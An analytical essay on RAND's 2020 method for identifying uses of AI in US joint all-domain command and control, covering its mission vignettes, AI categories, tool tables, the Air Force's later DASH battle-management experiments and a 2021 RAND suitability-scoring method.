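# The 2020 RAND method for finding uses of AI in joint all-domain command and control

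## The problem RAND was given and why it started from missions

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over assigned forces by planning, directing and assessing their operations. The US armed services have traditionally handled C2 separately for each domain (air, land, sea, space and cyberspace), over networks that could not exchange data. Joint all-domain command and control (JADC2) is the Defense Department's plan to connect these networks. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (Hoehn, 2021), a background paper for Congress, describes a single network carrying data from every service's sensors, with algorithms that identify targets and recommend a weapon for each. Defense officials compare it to Uber, whose software pairs riders with drivers based on distance and travel time.

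In 2019 Air Combat Command, which organizes, trains and equips the Air Force's combat units, asked RAND Project AIR FORCE where artificial intelligence could help. Project AIR FORCE is a division of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, and the Air Force's federally funded center for studies and analyses. The command's planning directorate specifically wanted recommendations for using AI, and automation more broadly, in deliberate planning, which is planning for tasks that commanders know about in advance. Dynamic planning deals with tasks that emerge once an operation is under way.

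Sherrill Lingel led the team, which also included Jeff Hagen, Eric Hastings, Mary Lee, Matthew Sargent, Matthew Walsh, Li Ang Zhang and David Blancett. They gave the Air Force a draft in September 2019, and RAND published the study the following year in two volumes. The public volume, *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), sets out the method, sketches three missions and lists the tools each mission would need. The companion volume, which adds Edward Geist and Liam Regan as authors, is not public. It contains the technical analysis, the assessment process and the full mission descriptions, so an outsider can follow the reasoning but often cannot check the evidence behind it.

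Lingel and colleagues read briefings, articles and technical reports on JADC2 and on "multidomain command and control", its earlier name, and concluded that the terms meant different things to different communities. Three ideas recurred: using effects from one domain alongside or in place of another's, sharing information across domains, and a common framework of command that permits both. In 2022, *What Is JADC2, and How Does It Relate to Training?*, by Marler, Sims and colleagues, still described the services' work as attempts to define a concept. The Pentagon now uses the name CJADC2, adding "combined". *Defense Command and Control*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists connections with international partners among CJADC2's aims.

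### The Air Operations Center and its cycle

The Air Force runs air campaigns from Air Operations Centers (AOCs), headquarters with large staffs that plan, direct and assess air operations. Lingel and colleagues list thirteen centers. Seven are regional, such as those at Ramstein in Germany and Hickam in Hawaii, and each works for a theater commander. The other six each cover a function, such as airlift, space or cyber operations. The model became well known in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Air Force has used it since.

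An AOC's work follows the air-tasking cycle, a nominal 72-hour process for turning a commander's aims into one day's orders and then assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force doctrine publication *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) divides the cycle into six stages. Staff set objectives, choose and study targets, and match weapons and aircraft to them. They then write and distribute the air tasking order, which assigns missions, normally for 24 hours. Units plan the details and fly the missions, and the staff assess what the missions achieved. Because every day needs its own order, a center usually has at least five in progress at once: one in strategy, one in detailed planning, one in production, one being flown and one under assessment.

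Some of the 72 hours is physically unavoidable, because ground crews have to prepare aircraft and aircrews have to plan and then fly in from distant bases. But Lingel and colleagues found that coordination meetings among components, commanders and levels of headquarters take up much of the cycle. Planners also pick munitions and aircraft one to three days ahead, commanders and lawyers review the plans at several levels, and the AOC releases them more than ten hours before execution so that wings and squadrons can work out the tactics. This planning and review lowers the risk to crews and civilians and uses aircraft efficiently. It worked well in steady campaigns against enemies who could do little to counter it.

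### The case against the cycle

The team argues that a war with China or Russia would be different because the United States would probably start on the defensive, trying to stop a plan already in motion. An adversary that can reach its objectives in 60 hours will have finished before a single 72-hour cycle is complete. The 60-hour figure is an illustration, not an estimate of any real war plan, and the team allows an exception for almost perfect preplanning. The argument still applies to any short war that opens with a surprise.

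Lingel and colleagues also criticize how the AOC assigns its staff. The strategy, combat plans, surveillance and air mobility staffs work almost entirely on deliberate planning. The dynamic targeting cell, which handles targets that turn up during execution, belongs to the Combat Operations Division, and almost half of that division works on defense. Yet in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they write, 79 percent of aimpoints were against targets planned outside the cycle.

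The 79 percent figure comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary that the air commander's staff compiled as the war was ending. The summary has no category for targets planned outside the cycle. The 79 percent is the share of aimpoints that aircraft struck in close air support and "kill-box" interdiction, meaning attacks on enemy forces inside a marked-off area. Dudney (2003), in *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers*, puts the same share at 78.4 percent (15,592 of 19,898) and describes it simply as support for ground forces. Crews on such missions often learn their exact target only in the air, so RAND's reading is a fair approximation. But the share of targets that planners had not foreseen may well have been lower than 79 percent. The coalition's prioritized target list also carried 12,893 aimpoints in support of the land campaign, and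 the published figures do not show how many of these were among the 15,592. The Air Force labeled only 842 missions "dynamic" or "time-sensitive."

In its doctrine, the U.S. Air Force also responds to the complaint about speed, calling it a misperception that a request must reach the AOC 72 to 96 hours before aircraft can strike. It says dynamic targeting can produce a strike within minutes of the information arriving. This is compatible with RAND's account, because the cycle gets armed aircraft, tankers and surveillance into the air, and dynamic targeting then redirects them.

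The team's case is stronger on the question of volume. For each late-found target, AOC staff have to pick a suitable aircraft, clear its route, arrange fuel for crews who may circle for hours, coordinate with whoever found the target and perhaps obtain approval to attack. They do this mostly by hand, talking to one another and searching unconnected databases. Lingel and colleagues judge that the present staff and tools could not handle this work for a large number of sorties. The Iraq figures give a sense of the labor involved even against a weak air force. The operations center for that war grew from 672 people to 1,966, although the U.S. Air Force does not break that total down by task.

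Two other weaknesses shaped the team's next steps. The centers in Hawaii and Germany, which would support a war against China or Russia, are in unhardened buildings above ground, so a strike on one could kill the people best qualified to run the campaign. Multidomain operations, which combine capabilities from several domains, also fit the cycle poorly because human liaisons have to translate space and cyber plans into the air schedule, and a cyber unit may need weeks or even years to get into an adversary's network.

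### Looking for openings in the existing process

The team nevertheless began with the existing AOC, which was the natural way to interpret the assignment. The researchers visited regional centers and interviewed operators. They examined technical documents on the AOC's baseline systems and its "mission threads", which trace how a job passes through the organization. They also asked staff how they used office software and about the classification levels of their products. They then used the statistical programming language R to map the existing processes as a network and look for places where automation or AI might fit.

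Lingel and colleagues found such places scattered throughout the AOC's work. They also found that space and cyber were largely disconnected from the process, and that the mix of secrecy levels was a significant complication for any AI tool. The details are in the companion volume. Publicly, they explain only briefly that they changed course because the approach kept to existing AOC processes, which were closely tied to the problems that had prompted the study.

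Because space and cyber barely appear in the process, searching it for uses of AI will turn up few ways to combine them with air power. The search will instead find better ways of doing what the AOC already does, such as producing slides for a commander's briefing faster. The 72-hour cycle, the single building and the preference for known targets would all remain. The authors still suggest that opportunities found this way could help current efforts to fix known shortfalls. They conclude that adding automation and AI to the existing cycle is probably necessary but not sufficient.

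### Starting from missions instead

For their second attempt, the researchers reversed the order. They started with concepts of operations, which describe how forces would carry out a kind of mission, and asked what command steps each concept would require. They then asked which kinds of AI might perform those steps. They also wrote three vignettes, short mission scenarios detailed enough to show who must decide what and with which data. They set the new command processes ten years ahead, around 2029, and assumed that authority would be spread over more locations than today, and the processes do not require an AOC building.

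The first vignette is the suppression of enemy air defenses, a mission the Air Force has long performed but now has less time to complete. A modern surface-to-air missile unit can switch on its tracking radar, fire, pack up and start moving within five to 30 minutes. In RAND's version, aircraft, satellites and monitoring of the enemy's air defense network all help to find the launcher. Decoys are used to get the unit to switch on its radar, jamming aircraft cover the attack, cyber operators delay the enemy's tracking data or insert false targets, and Army rockets may deliver the strike. All of these capabilities exist, at least in theory. Lingel and colleagues think it very unlikely that today's forces could improvise such a combination, let alone do so before the launcher has moved.

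The disaster relief vignette has no enemy. The team modeled it on two American operations after the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident in Japan: Tomodachi, which supported the Japanese response, and Pacific Passage, which evacuated more than 7,000 US military families. The task is to get civilians out of a foreign country during a similar nuclear disaster. Planners have to locate evacuees and match them with aircraft, ships and ground transport, drawing on surveillance drones, commercial satellites and public information. In the redrawn process, evacuees fill the role that targets have in a strike mission, which shows how much of the command work is the same.

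The remaining vignette is more about a new type of force than a mission. Hundreds of small, reusable drones watch an area of about 10,000 square kilometers, which in the team's example is over the Taiwan Strait. The drones fly and operate their sensors autonomously, but only a detection that combines data from several of them can trigger an attack. Air defenses would shoot down a fair number, so crews at scattered sites keep launching replacements. The AOC does nothing like this today, and the idea would not fit easily with its cycle, airspace procedures or rules of engagement.

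Starting from missions reveals needs that a study of present AOC work would miss, such as sending technical settings to hundreds of drones at once. The Air Force's in-house software unit, Kessel Run, instead builds applications around the daily problems of AOC staff. Lingel and colleagues credit it with real savings, but they also point out that most of those staff have never taken part in a multidomain operation or a high-end war, so their requests may reflect routine needs.

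The needs identified this way are only as good as the concepts behind them. RAND wrote cautiously that recent wargames had "suggested" new concepts that would "purportedly" be cost-effective. It traces the air-defense vignette to wargames that Air Combat Command held with the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, but the drone concept to unpublished RAND research and the evacuation to events of 2011. The evacuation also does not fit well with RAND's stated aim of starting from the concepts that a war between major powers would require, and the public volume gives no rule for choosing these three missions over others. The change of approach also moved the study away from deliberate planning, which Air Combat Command had asked about. The air-defense vignette is almost entirely about dynamic targeting.

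Assuming that command will be distributed is also risky. Hoehn reports that skeptics doubt whether a JADC2 network could work reliably under electronic attack and ask who would hold authority across domains. RAND's vignettes do not settle who would hold authority either. For the drones, RAND names several headquarters that might write the plan or control the mission but does not choose among them.

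To address these problems, Lingel and colleagues want the Air Force to test each concept repeatedly, first in wargames and tabletop exercises, then in command-post exercises and live flying, and to revise the list of needed tools as the concept changes. That makes the quality of the games important. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey (2026) reports a top Air Force official's prediction that AI will transform wargames in the coming years.

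## Matching each command step to a kind of AI

Lingel and colleagues turned each vignette into a flow chart of the command process as it might look around 2029. They sorted each chart's contents into software tasks, human decisions and outside information, and asked which kind of AI might do the software tasks. The public volume explains these choices only for the air-defense mission, in a sentence or two each.

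### The flow charts

Each chart has three rows. In the air-defense chart, the top row runs from detecting a target to choosing a course of action, or candidate plan for dealing with it. The middle row finds the resources the plan needs. The bottom row covers the mission and ends with an assessment of the result. A sensor report enters at the top left, and a decisionmaker judges whether the target deserves resources. If it does, software recommends a "play", or general plan, and other software looks for specific units to carry it out. The evacuation chart has the same three rows, while the drone chart moves from choosing a surveillance system to planning and then flying its mission.

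Red marks the candidates for software, black parallelograms mark decisions that would probably stay with people, and black rectangles mark outside inputs such as intelligence reports. But the meaning of red varies by chart. It marks processes that look suitable for AI in the air-defense chart and processes that look promising for automation in the drone chart. In the evacuation chart, it marks products and processes that do not exist yet or that nobody has automated. AI could not necessarily supply a missing tool. For example, a shared picture of a multinational operation might be missing because the countries have not agreed on what to share.

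Lingel and colleagues also concede in a footnote that simple automation may be enough in many instances, but their charts do not separate those instances from ones that need AI. Anyone repeating the exercise would benefit from using different marks for "no tool exists", "ordinary software would do" and "this needs AI", because the three require very different spending.

### Six kinds of AI

The team took its categories from the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

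| Category | What it does | Use that RAND saw in command and control |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Detects and classifies objects in images | Processing and combining intelligence from several sources |
| Natural language processing | Recognizes and translates speech and text | Extracting intelligence; monitoring friendly chat and routing messages to the people who need them |
| Expert systems | Apply rules written from specialists' knowledge | Recommending actions that would meet a commander's objectives |
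| Planners | Solve scheduling and resource-allocation problems | Pairing air, space and cyber resources with targets and timing their use |
| Machine learning | Learns a task from examples or by trial and error | Learning tasks where expert knowledge is missing or nobody knows the best tactics |
| Robotics | Combines sensing, planning and action in a physical machine | None listed |

Lingel and colleagues write that the first five categories have clear applications to JADC2, but don't explain why they leave out robotics. Their definition suggests a reason: robotics combines methods from the other categories in a machine that acts on the physical world, whereas command involves handling information and making decisions. The drone vignette blurs this distinction a little, because its hundreds of self-flying aircraft are robots, and the team separately recommends developing algorithms for their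 cooperative flight. That software arguably belongs to the force under command rather than to the headquarters, but drones that divide up the areas to observe among themselves are doing some of the work a headquarters used to do.

### Seven matches for the air-defense mission

The air-defense chart produced seven items. For one of them, play recommendation, the team suggests an expert system, simulation of many combat scenarios, or generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks in which one produces examples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The team does not choose among the three in the public volume. The adversarial networks are an odd candidate because, in a later chapter on explaining AI's outputs, the team remarks that they may be less useful outside visual applications.

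Software must then find resources for the play in the common operating picture, the shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. The team suggests using language processing to extract some of this information, because it is in forms that ordinary software cannot search, such as a PowerPoint briefing or a chat message with a new time for a cyber operation. Choosing among the available resources to minimize opportunity cost is a separate item, for which the team proposes a kind of market.

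The next item, "machine learning", is a technique, whereas the other six on the list are jobs. The team does not match machine learning to a command step. The accompanying text is about how simulations and live exercises such as Red Flag could provide training data for algorithms like those that play strategy games.

The team expected that language software trained on military chat rooms could easily write tasking messages and could probably answer simple requests for clarification. Replanning means giving surveillance and strike aircraft new routes and tasks as the situation changes. Of the seven, replanning has the firmest support, because software that plans routes around threats and fuel limits was already well developed. The team wrote that assessment may be one of the areas most ripe for AI, and suggested using image recognition, language processing, and either expert systems or unsupervised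 learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data. They gave no public evidence for this claim, and needing several techniques could equally mean that the job is hard.

### Pricing an aircraft's time

The opportunity cost of using an aircraft is the value of what it would otherwise have been doing. Lingel and colleagues borrow their market from a 2018 briefing by Craig Lawrence of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Each unit with something to offer, such as a sensor or a weapon, has a "virtual liaison", software that offers the unit's services at a price. Those with a mission to accomplish act as customers, and the marketplace matches them with units.

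In an invented example from the evacuation, a group of evacuees needs a flight and two aircraft could carry them. Aircraft A would have to give up a task worth 8, and Aircraft B a task worth 3. If each liaison bids the value of the task its aircraft would give up, the job goes to B, and the operation as a whole loses 3 instead of 8. A planner who considers only distance might pick A because it is closer. If A has finished its task an hour later, its bid drops to zero and the next group should fly with A.

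Lingel and colleagues caution that the hard part is calculating the price and choosing its units. The 8 and 3 in the example must be amounts of something, and if A is delivering medical supplies while B is measuring radiation, somebody has to put both tasks on one scale. Their answer is that each supplier should in theory know what it is doing and when, and the planning process should already have set the priority of those tasks. Software could then calculate a price that changes over time.

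That answer is too optimistic, because priorities only rank tasks, and the market works with numerical values. Suppose B breaks down and the alternative to A is a pair of helicopters, each giving up a task worth 3. Sending the helicopters is better because it gives up 6 in total, while sending A gives up 8. A planner who knows only that A's task outranks each helicopter's task can't tell whether it outranks both together. The air-defense mission also deals with targets that turn up during execution, so a unit may well be busy with a task that was never given a priority during planning.

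### The evacuation and the drones

The evacuation chart produced six items. Three are close to items from the air-defense list: minimizing opportunity cost, writing messages and evaluating the operation as it goes. The others are a shared operating picture for several countries, a planner for evacuees and their routes, and a tool for judging which resources suit a task. The public volume does not assign techniques to these six, but it does describe disaster-response AI already in development. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, was building Fireline and Floodline, which used computer vision to find the edges of fires and floods in sensor video and draw them on maps. The center also planned to use language processing on information from hospitals, social media and the federal emergency agency. These tools would help fill in the shared picture but would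 not match evacuees with transport, which is the harder part of the vignette.

The drone chart produced nine items, many of them closer to routine administration than to AI. These include clearing airspace, issuing a launch and recovery schedule, allocating communications bandwidth and alerting the people who will receive the data. The most novel item is producing a mission plan for hundreds of identical aircraft, including the technical settings for their automatic target recognition. Lingel and colleagues did not expect this to be technically difficult. They thought the main problems might be policy questions: which headquarters should produce the plan, how it would fit with other tasking orders, and who would have authority during the mission.

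The drones do need AI on board, for cooperative flight and target recognition. The team rightly notes that AI that works fairly well most of the time suits a force that can accept losing some of its aircraft. It suits an evacuation much less, since a mistake there could leave people behind. The charts don't show how much error each step can tolerate, which would have been useful.

### How well the categories hold up

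The six categories overlap, partly because some are kinds of problem, such as planning and vision, while others are ways of solving problems, such as expert systems and machine learning. Lingel and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning can work together with any of the first four categories. They also use software for real-time strategy games both as an achievement of planners and as the model for the machine-learning item. If a step is labeled "planner", engineers therefore still have to decide whether to write the rules or train a network, and those two choices need different data and different people.

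The categories also predate general-purpose language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then converse, summarize documents, write code and draft plans. A single model could attempt to recommend a play, read the slides and chat messages, write the orders and help with the assessment. In 2020 Lingel and colleagues judged extended two-way conversation much harder than writing messages, and probably unnecessary for the mission. Language models now routinely hold long conversations. The team had warned that its judgments rested on current or near-future technology and might underestimate later advances, as they did for conversation.

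The list of command steps is less dated than the list of AI techniques, because planners still have to find out what is available and decide what to give up, whatever software they use.

### The Air Force's own breakdown

The Air Force has since built its own breakdown, the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. In the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* (2024), Brigadier General Daniel Clayton, who led the work, traced it to a January 2022 request from the Secretary of the Air Force for specific, measurable improvements to command and control. Clayton's team divided military operations into eight areas of decision, including planning, command and battle management (roughly, directing forces during a fight). It then split planning into 12 subfunctions and battle management into 13, each meant to be handled by a "microservice", a small program that does one job. Clayton said that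 even the tens of thousands of planning and battle management decisions in the first 12 hours of a war in the Pacific would fit into those 25 subfunctions. By 2025 the full model had grown to 52 kinds of choice, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

The model's purpose is much the same as that of RAND's colored charts. Colonel Jonathan Zall, a member of the team, says in Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* that the model helps identify which tasks suit machines and which require people. But RAND wrote the vignettes first and derived the steps from them, so each mission has its own chart. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024) criticizes this kind of diagram, arguing that one-off processes do not scale. The Air Force instead defines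 the functions independently of any mission, then uses vignettes to measure how well different systems perform them.

RAND's order is better for finding new needs, as the drone settings showed. The Air Force's order makes it possible to compare two tools that do the same job. It also avoids outdated categories, because the model specifies a decision and leaves the technique to the developer.

### The DASH experiments

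The Air Force was testing software for individual functions of the model by December 2023. Clayton told the Mitchell Institute audience that a new program tried that month matched weapons to targets better than an earlier baseline. Brown describes a September 2024 test on generating courses of action. In 2025 the Air Force began a series of such tests called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each event lasts about two weeks and focuses on a single function. Company teams and one military team write tools at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, alongside the battle managers who will try them.

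The function tested in April 2025 was "perceive actionable entity", which means working out which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, are possible, permissible and desirable toward something on the battlefield. Battle managers went through one scenario without the tools and then similar scenarios with them. Henley (2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh with the tools, in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an account by the Air Force's public affairs staff. The software produced three times as many valid solutions and made errors at about the human rate. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the run without tools always came first.

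In July 2025 the function was "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system for a given target. This is close to RAND's resource selection. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that recommendations took under ten seconds and that there were 30 times as many options as people produced alone. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could read under pressure, so how the options are ranked matters more than how many there are. DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the event, reports that the tools gave battle managers a ranked list, often with reasons.

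Officers gave very different figures for the AI's speed in that round. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action and that AI produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. The two men were probably measuring different things, so the figures are good evidence only that the software was much faster.

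The quality of the plans is less clear. Claude said not all of them were viable and the errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. Ohlund said error rates were comparable to people's, and that one fix to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Nobody made that fix during the event, so the higher figure is a projection.

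The task in the third round, in the fall of 2025, was to generate complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. The tools took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The best tool's options were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the options people produced.

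Those percentages compare the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance, and Henley gives no average for the tools. The conditions were also hard on the people. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that organizers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems across several domains, with one hour to solve them. Most had trained for air operations, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot it under stress.

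The winning tool's developers had prepared that briefing for it by standardizing all the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form the software could use. The time of "less than a minute" does not appear to include this work. RAND assigned nearly the same job to language processing, which was meant to get information out of documents that machines cannot easily read, but in the best case on record people did much of it beforehand. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can execute.

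The experiments have not yet shown much about opportunity cost. After the July 2025 round, Ohlund said the next round would help show what opportunities each option gained or lost. When he described the results, he listed risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routing, but did not mention the tasks a plan would take resources away from.

In May 2026 the Air Force tried the three functions together. Tools from separate companies recommended actions, matched each action with the best capability, and then added the support that the match needed. A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), one captain said that a tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. That is one team's experience, again after a week of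 practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends matched previous rounds but that the analysis was still going on (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Chaining tools also makes the accuracy of each one more important. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73 percent of the time.

The Air Force held another round in July 2026, on recommending actions and generating courses of action. Henley gives no figures for speed or validity in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Ohlund said the series was moving toward ambiguous problems in which battle managers must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Such problems are closer to real command, but they will make it harder for judges to agree on which plans are valid.

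## Comparing the candidates without a ranking

In their public volume, Lingel and colleagues condense the three missions' lists of applications into a table of ten tools and mark which missions would use each one. They do not rank the applications there.

| Tool | Air defense | Evacuation | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing airspace | yes | yes | yes |
| Shared multinational picture of all domains | yes | yes | |
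| Identifying resources | yes | yes | |
| Selecting resources at the lowest opportunity cost | yes | yes | |
| Writing chat and other messages | yes | yes | |
| Evaluating the current operation | yes | yes | |
| Recommending a play | yes | | yes |
| Planning intelligence collection | yes | | yes |
| Planning strikes and their support | yes | | |
| Planning for evacuees | | yes | |

One tool would serve all three missions, seven would serve two, and two would serve only one. A similar table covers 31 data inputs. Ten of them are needed for all three missions, including weather, rules of engagement, task priorities and the plan for friendly forces. Another eleven are needed for two missions, and the last ten for only one. Nine of those ten are for the evacuation.

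### What the count depends on

The air-defense mission would use nine of the ten tools, including every tool that exactly two missions would use. It would share six tools with the evacuation and three with the drones, but the evacuation and the drones would share only airspace clearance. If RAND had studied just those two missions, eight of the other tools would have had a single user and strike planning would have had none. Most of the overlap therefore involves air defense, and a team that had started from different missions could have reported much less of it.

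The overlap in data inputs depends less on air defense. Without that mission, the evacuation and the drones would still share ten of the twelve inputs that the drones need. Those two missions have very little else in common, so many other missions probably need the same ten. Admittedly, any planner would have listed some of them, such as weather, without a study.

The count also depends on how finely the team divided the tools. The drone chart's nine items became only three marks in the table, and the most novel item, the mission plan for the whole fleet, has no row of its own. The table has separate rows for planning for collection, strikes and evacuees, although Lingel and colleagues discuss automated planners just below it as a single long-standing line of research. A single "planner" row would have applied to all three missions and tied with airspace clearance for first place.

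Airspace clearance has little support. It appears only under the drones in the written lists of opportunities, and the team does not explain in the text why the table adds it to the other two missions. The addition is plausible, since both put aircraft into crowded airspace.

Lingel and colleagues also describe the common operating picture and operational assessment (the continuing measurement of progress toward an operation's objectives) as capabilities common to all operations. Yet the table lists only two missions that use the shared picture, and only two that use the evaluator, the tool closest to assessment. The data table may partly explain this, because it lists the picture of friendly forces as an input to all three missions. If other tools cannot work without that picture, the Air Force should build it early regardless of how many missions use it directly, because a count of missions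 does not capture this kind of dependence.

### Breadth, value and readiness

Lingel and colleagues write in their summary that focusing investment requires understanding which applications would most increase operational effectiveness for a given concept of operations. The tables do not show this. Automatic airspace clearance has three users and the strike planner has one, but clearing airspace automatically might save each mission a few minutes, while a good strike planner might determine whether aircraft reach a missile launcher before it moves. The tables also leave out what each tool would cost and how hard it would be to build, and they give an evacuation the same weight as a war over Taiwan.

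Ranking the candidates by readiness would give yet another order. The team called assessment perhaps the area most "ripe" for AI but expected infrastructure to be the largest obstacle to using it there, so "ripe" presumably describes the AI techniques rather than the infrastructure. It does not say how the Air Force should weigh a tool that is ready against one that many missions need.

The RAND report describes its vignettes as simplified illustrations and says that three of them cannot cover the variety of missions the Air Force may have to carry out. It suggests repeating the exercise with more missions to help set priorities, and it assigns the prioritizing of algorithms to the Air Force Warfighting Integration Center, the service's office for developing future concepts. That is a reasonable defense of the tables as a demonstration. More missions would also make the estimate of breadth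 steadier, but they would not measure value, and somebody would still have to decide how much each mission matters. For example, adding ten relief operations would push the tools from the evacuation vignette up the list without making them any more useful against China.

### A scored method from 2021

A separate RAND project for the Air Force Research Laboratory took up a related question and tried to measure how well a given AI system suits a given command process. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues reported the work in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (2021). Matthew Walsh and Eric Hastings belonged to both teams, and Edward Geist had worked on the companion volume.

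Walsh and colleagues rated ten games and ten command processes on ten characteristics that make a problem hard, such as a fast tempo, scarce data or high stakes. Each rating runs from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). For tempo, a 1 means planners have days to respond, a 2 means hours and a 4 means seconds.

The ratings can be used to check an argument that Lingel and colleagues had based on games. They cited AlphaZero (chess and Go), Libratus (poker) and AlphaStar (the real-time strategy game StarCraft II). AI had progressed from winning turn-based games with full information to winning games with partial information and continuous play. Lingel and colleagues thought the games were becoming more like military command, so AI might be able to handle some real-time military decisions made with imperfect information.

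StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build units and attack one another, best supports the RAND report's argument. The table compares it with the master air attack plan, which assigns aircraft and tankers to a day's missions.

| What makes the problem hard | StarCraft II | Master air attack plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fast tempo | 4 | 2 |
| Changing environment | 0 | 2 |
| Complexity | 2 | 2 |
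| Difficulty of splitting it into parts | 3 | 2 |
| Scarce data | 0 | 3 |
| Noise in the signals | 1 | 1 |
| Unpredictable effects of actions | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete information | 2 | 2 |
| High stakes | 0 | 3 |

Lingel and colleagues were right about the features they named. By these ratings, StarCraft II is as complex as the attack plan, has as much hidden information and is faster. The gap comes from features they did not mention. A computer can play StarCraft II against itself as often as its developers like, so training data is practically unlimited. Simulators for air attack plans exist, but exploring every possibility with them can take too much computing. Nobody dies if the software loses a game, and the game's rules stay fixed, whereas the commander's guidance and the battlefield change.

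Across the whole sample, 30 percent of the ratings for games were above zero, compared with 93 percent for command processes. Those figures somewhat overstate the difference, because the ten games include tic-tac-toe and Tetris and because a rating of 1 counts the same as a 4. For poker, bridge and StarCraft II together, the share is 53 percent. If only ratings of 2 or more count, the shares are 28 percent for all ten games and 70 percent for command processes, which is still a large gap.

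The ratings are also less reliable than they look. In their technical volume, Walsh and colleagues report that two team members rated each game and never differed by more than one point. For each command process, though, they relied on a single officer with at least two years' experience of the job, so they could not measure how closely two officers would have agreed.

One of their experiments tested the argument from games more directly, using StarCraft II as a simulated battlefield in which an aircraft had to recognize targets. One version of the software learned only by trial and error, and the other also received recommendations from an expert system. According to Walsh and colleagues, only the combined version was robust when the sensor was noisy. So even in a game, one realistic difficulty caused trouble for trial-and-error learning, the method that had made game-playing AI famous.

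Lingel was more cautious in RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021), a paper for an air chiefs' conference in Dubai. She warned that techniques from games would remain hard to use for some command functions because of incomplete information, poor data and the enemy's actions. Judging by the ratings, incomplete information is the weakest of these reasons, because poker and bridge involve more hidden information than the attack plan does. She expected other techniques to be easier to apply, such as predicting the status of aircraft in a theater. Such predictions are not among the ten tools from 2020, although they would help with identifying resources.

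RAND finished this work before general-purpose language models came into wide use, and none of the ten AI systems that Walsh and colleagues rated was one. The DASH experiments have since tested AI on planning itself. The tools planned faster than people, and the best tool's plans were valid more often, so AI can plan outside games. But the experiments had a fixed briefing, hand-prepared data and no real stakes, which removed much of what separates the attack plan from StarCraft II. They are therefore weaker evidence of how the tools would cope with missing data and changing orders.

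### Matching two algorithms to the attack plan

To compare possible solutions, Walsh and colleagues rated AI systems from 0 to 4 on eight capabilities. These are computational efficiency, data efficiency, soundness (giving only valid answers), optimality (giving the best answer), robustness, learning, explainability and assuredness (experts can confirm that the system works as intended). They invited 50 AI researchers to a panel, which judged how important each capability is for each of the ten characteristics. The panel rated the capability as extremely important in 36 of the 80 pairs.

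The suitability score uses only those 36 pairs. The analyst multiplies the problem's rating by the system's rating for each pair, then adds up the products. For example, the panel linked a fast tempo with computational efficiency. The attack plan is rated 2 for tempo, so an algorithm rated 4 for efficiency gains eight points and an algorithm rated 0 gains none.

Walsh and colleagues applied this to two ways of writing the attack plan. A greedy heuristic schedules the most important mission it can, then the next, until the aircraft or the hours run out. A mixed-integer program searches for the combination of missions with the highest total value. The heuristic scored 199 and the integer program 176. The heuristic gained 24 points for efficiency (speed) and eight for being easier to explain, and lost nine because its plans are further from optimal. Efficiency counted for so much because the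 panel had linked it with three characteristics of the problem and optimality with only one.

Walsh and colleagues then ran both algorithms on a test problem with 20 aircraft, four tankers and 50 possible missions. The heuristic took two seconds to produce a plan within 17 percent of the best possible value. The integer program took ten minutes to find a better plan and ten hours to get within 2 percent. The two plans included almost the same number of missions, 31 and 32, but the integer program timed missions in the same area so they could share a tanker. Each of its tanker flights refueled 7.5 missions on average, compared with 2.6 in the heuristic's plan.

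Two shifts of planners currently spend 24 hours on each attack plan, so waiting ten minutes for a better one would add little time. For deliberate planning, the test therefore favors the integer program, despite its lower score. The heuristic would be more useful when a plan fails during flight and staff need a new one in seconds. A real campaign would involve far more than the test's 20 aircraft, which could slow the integer program badly. The test also assumed that every aircraft was available all day. Walsh and colleagues concluded that a combination of the two algorithms suits the job better than either alone.

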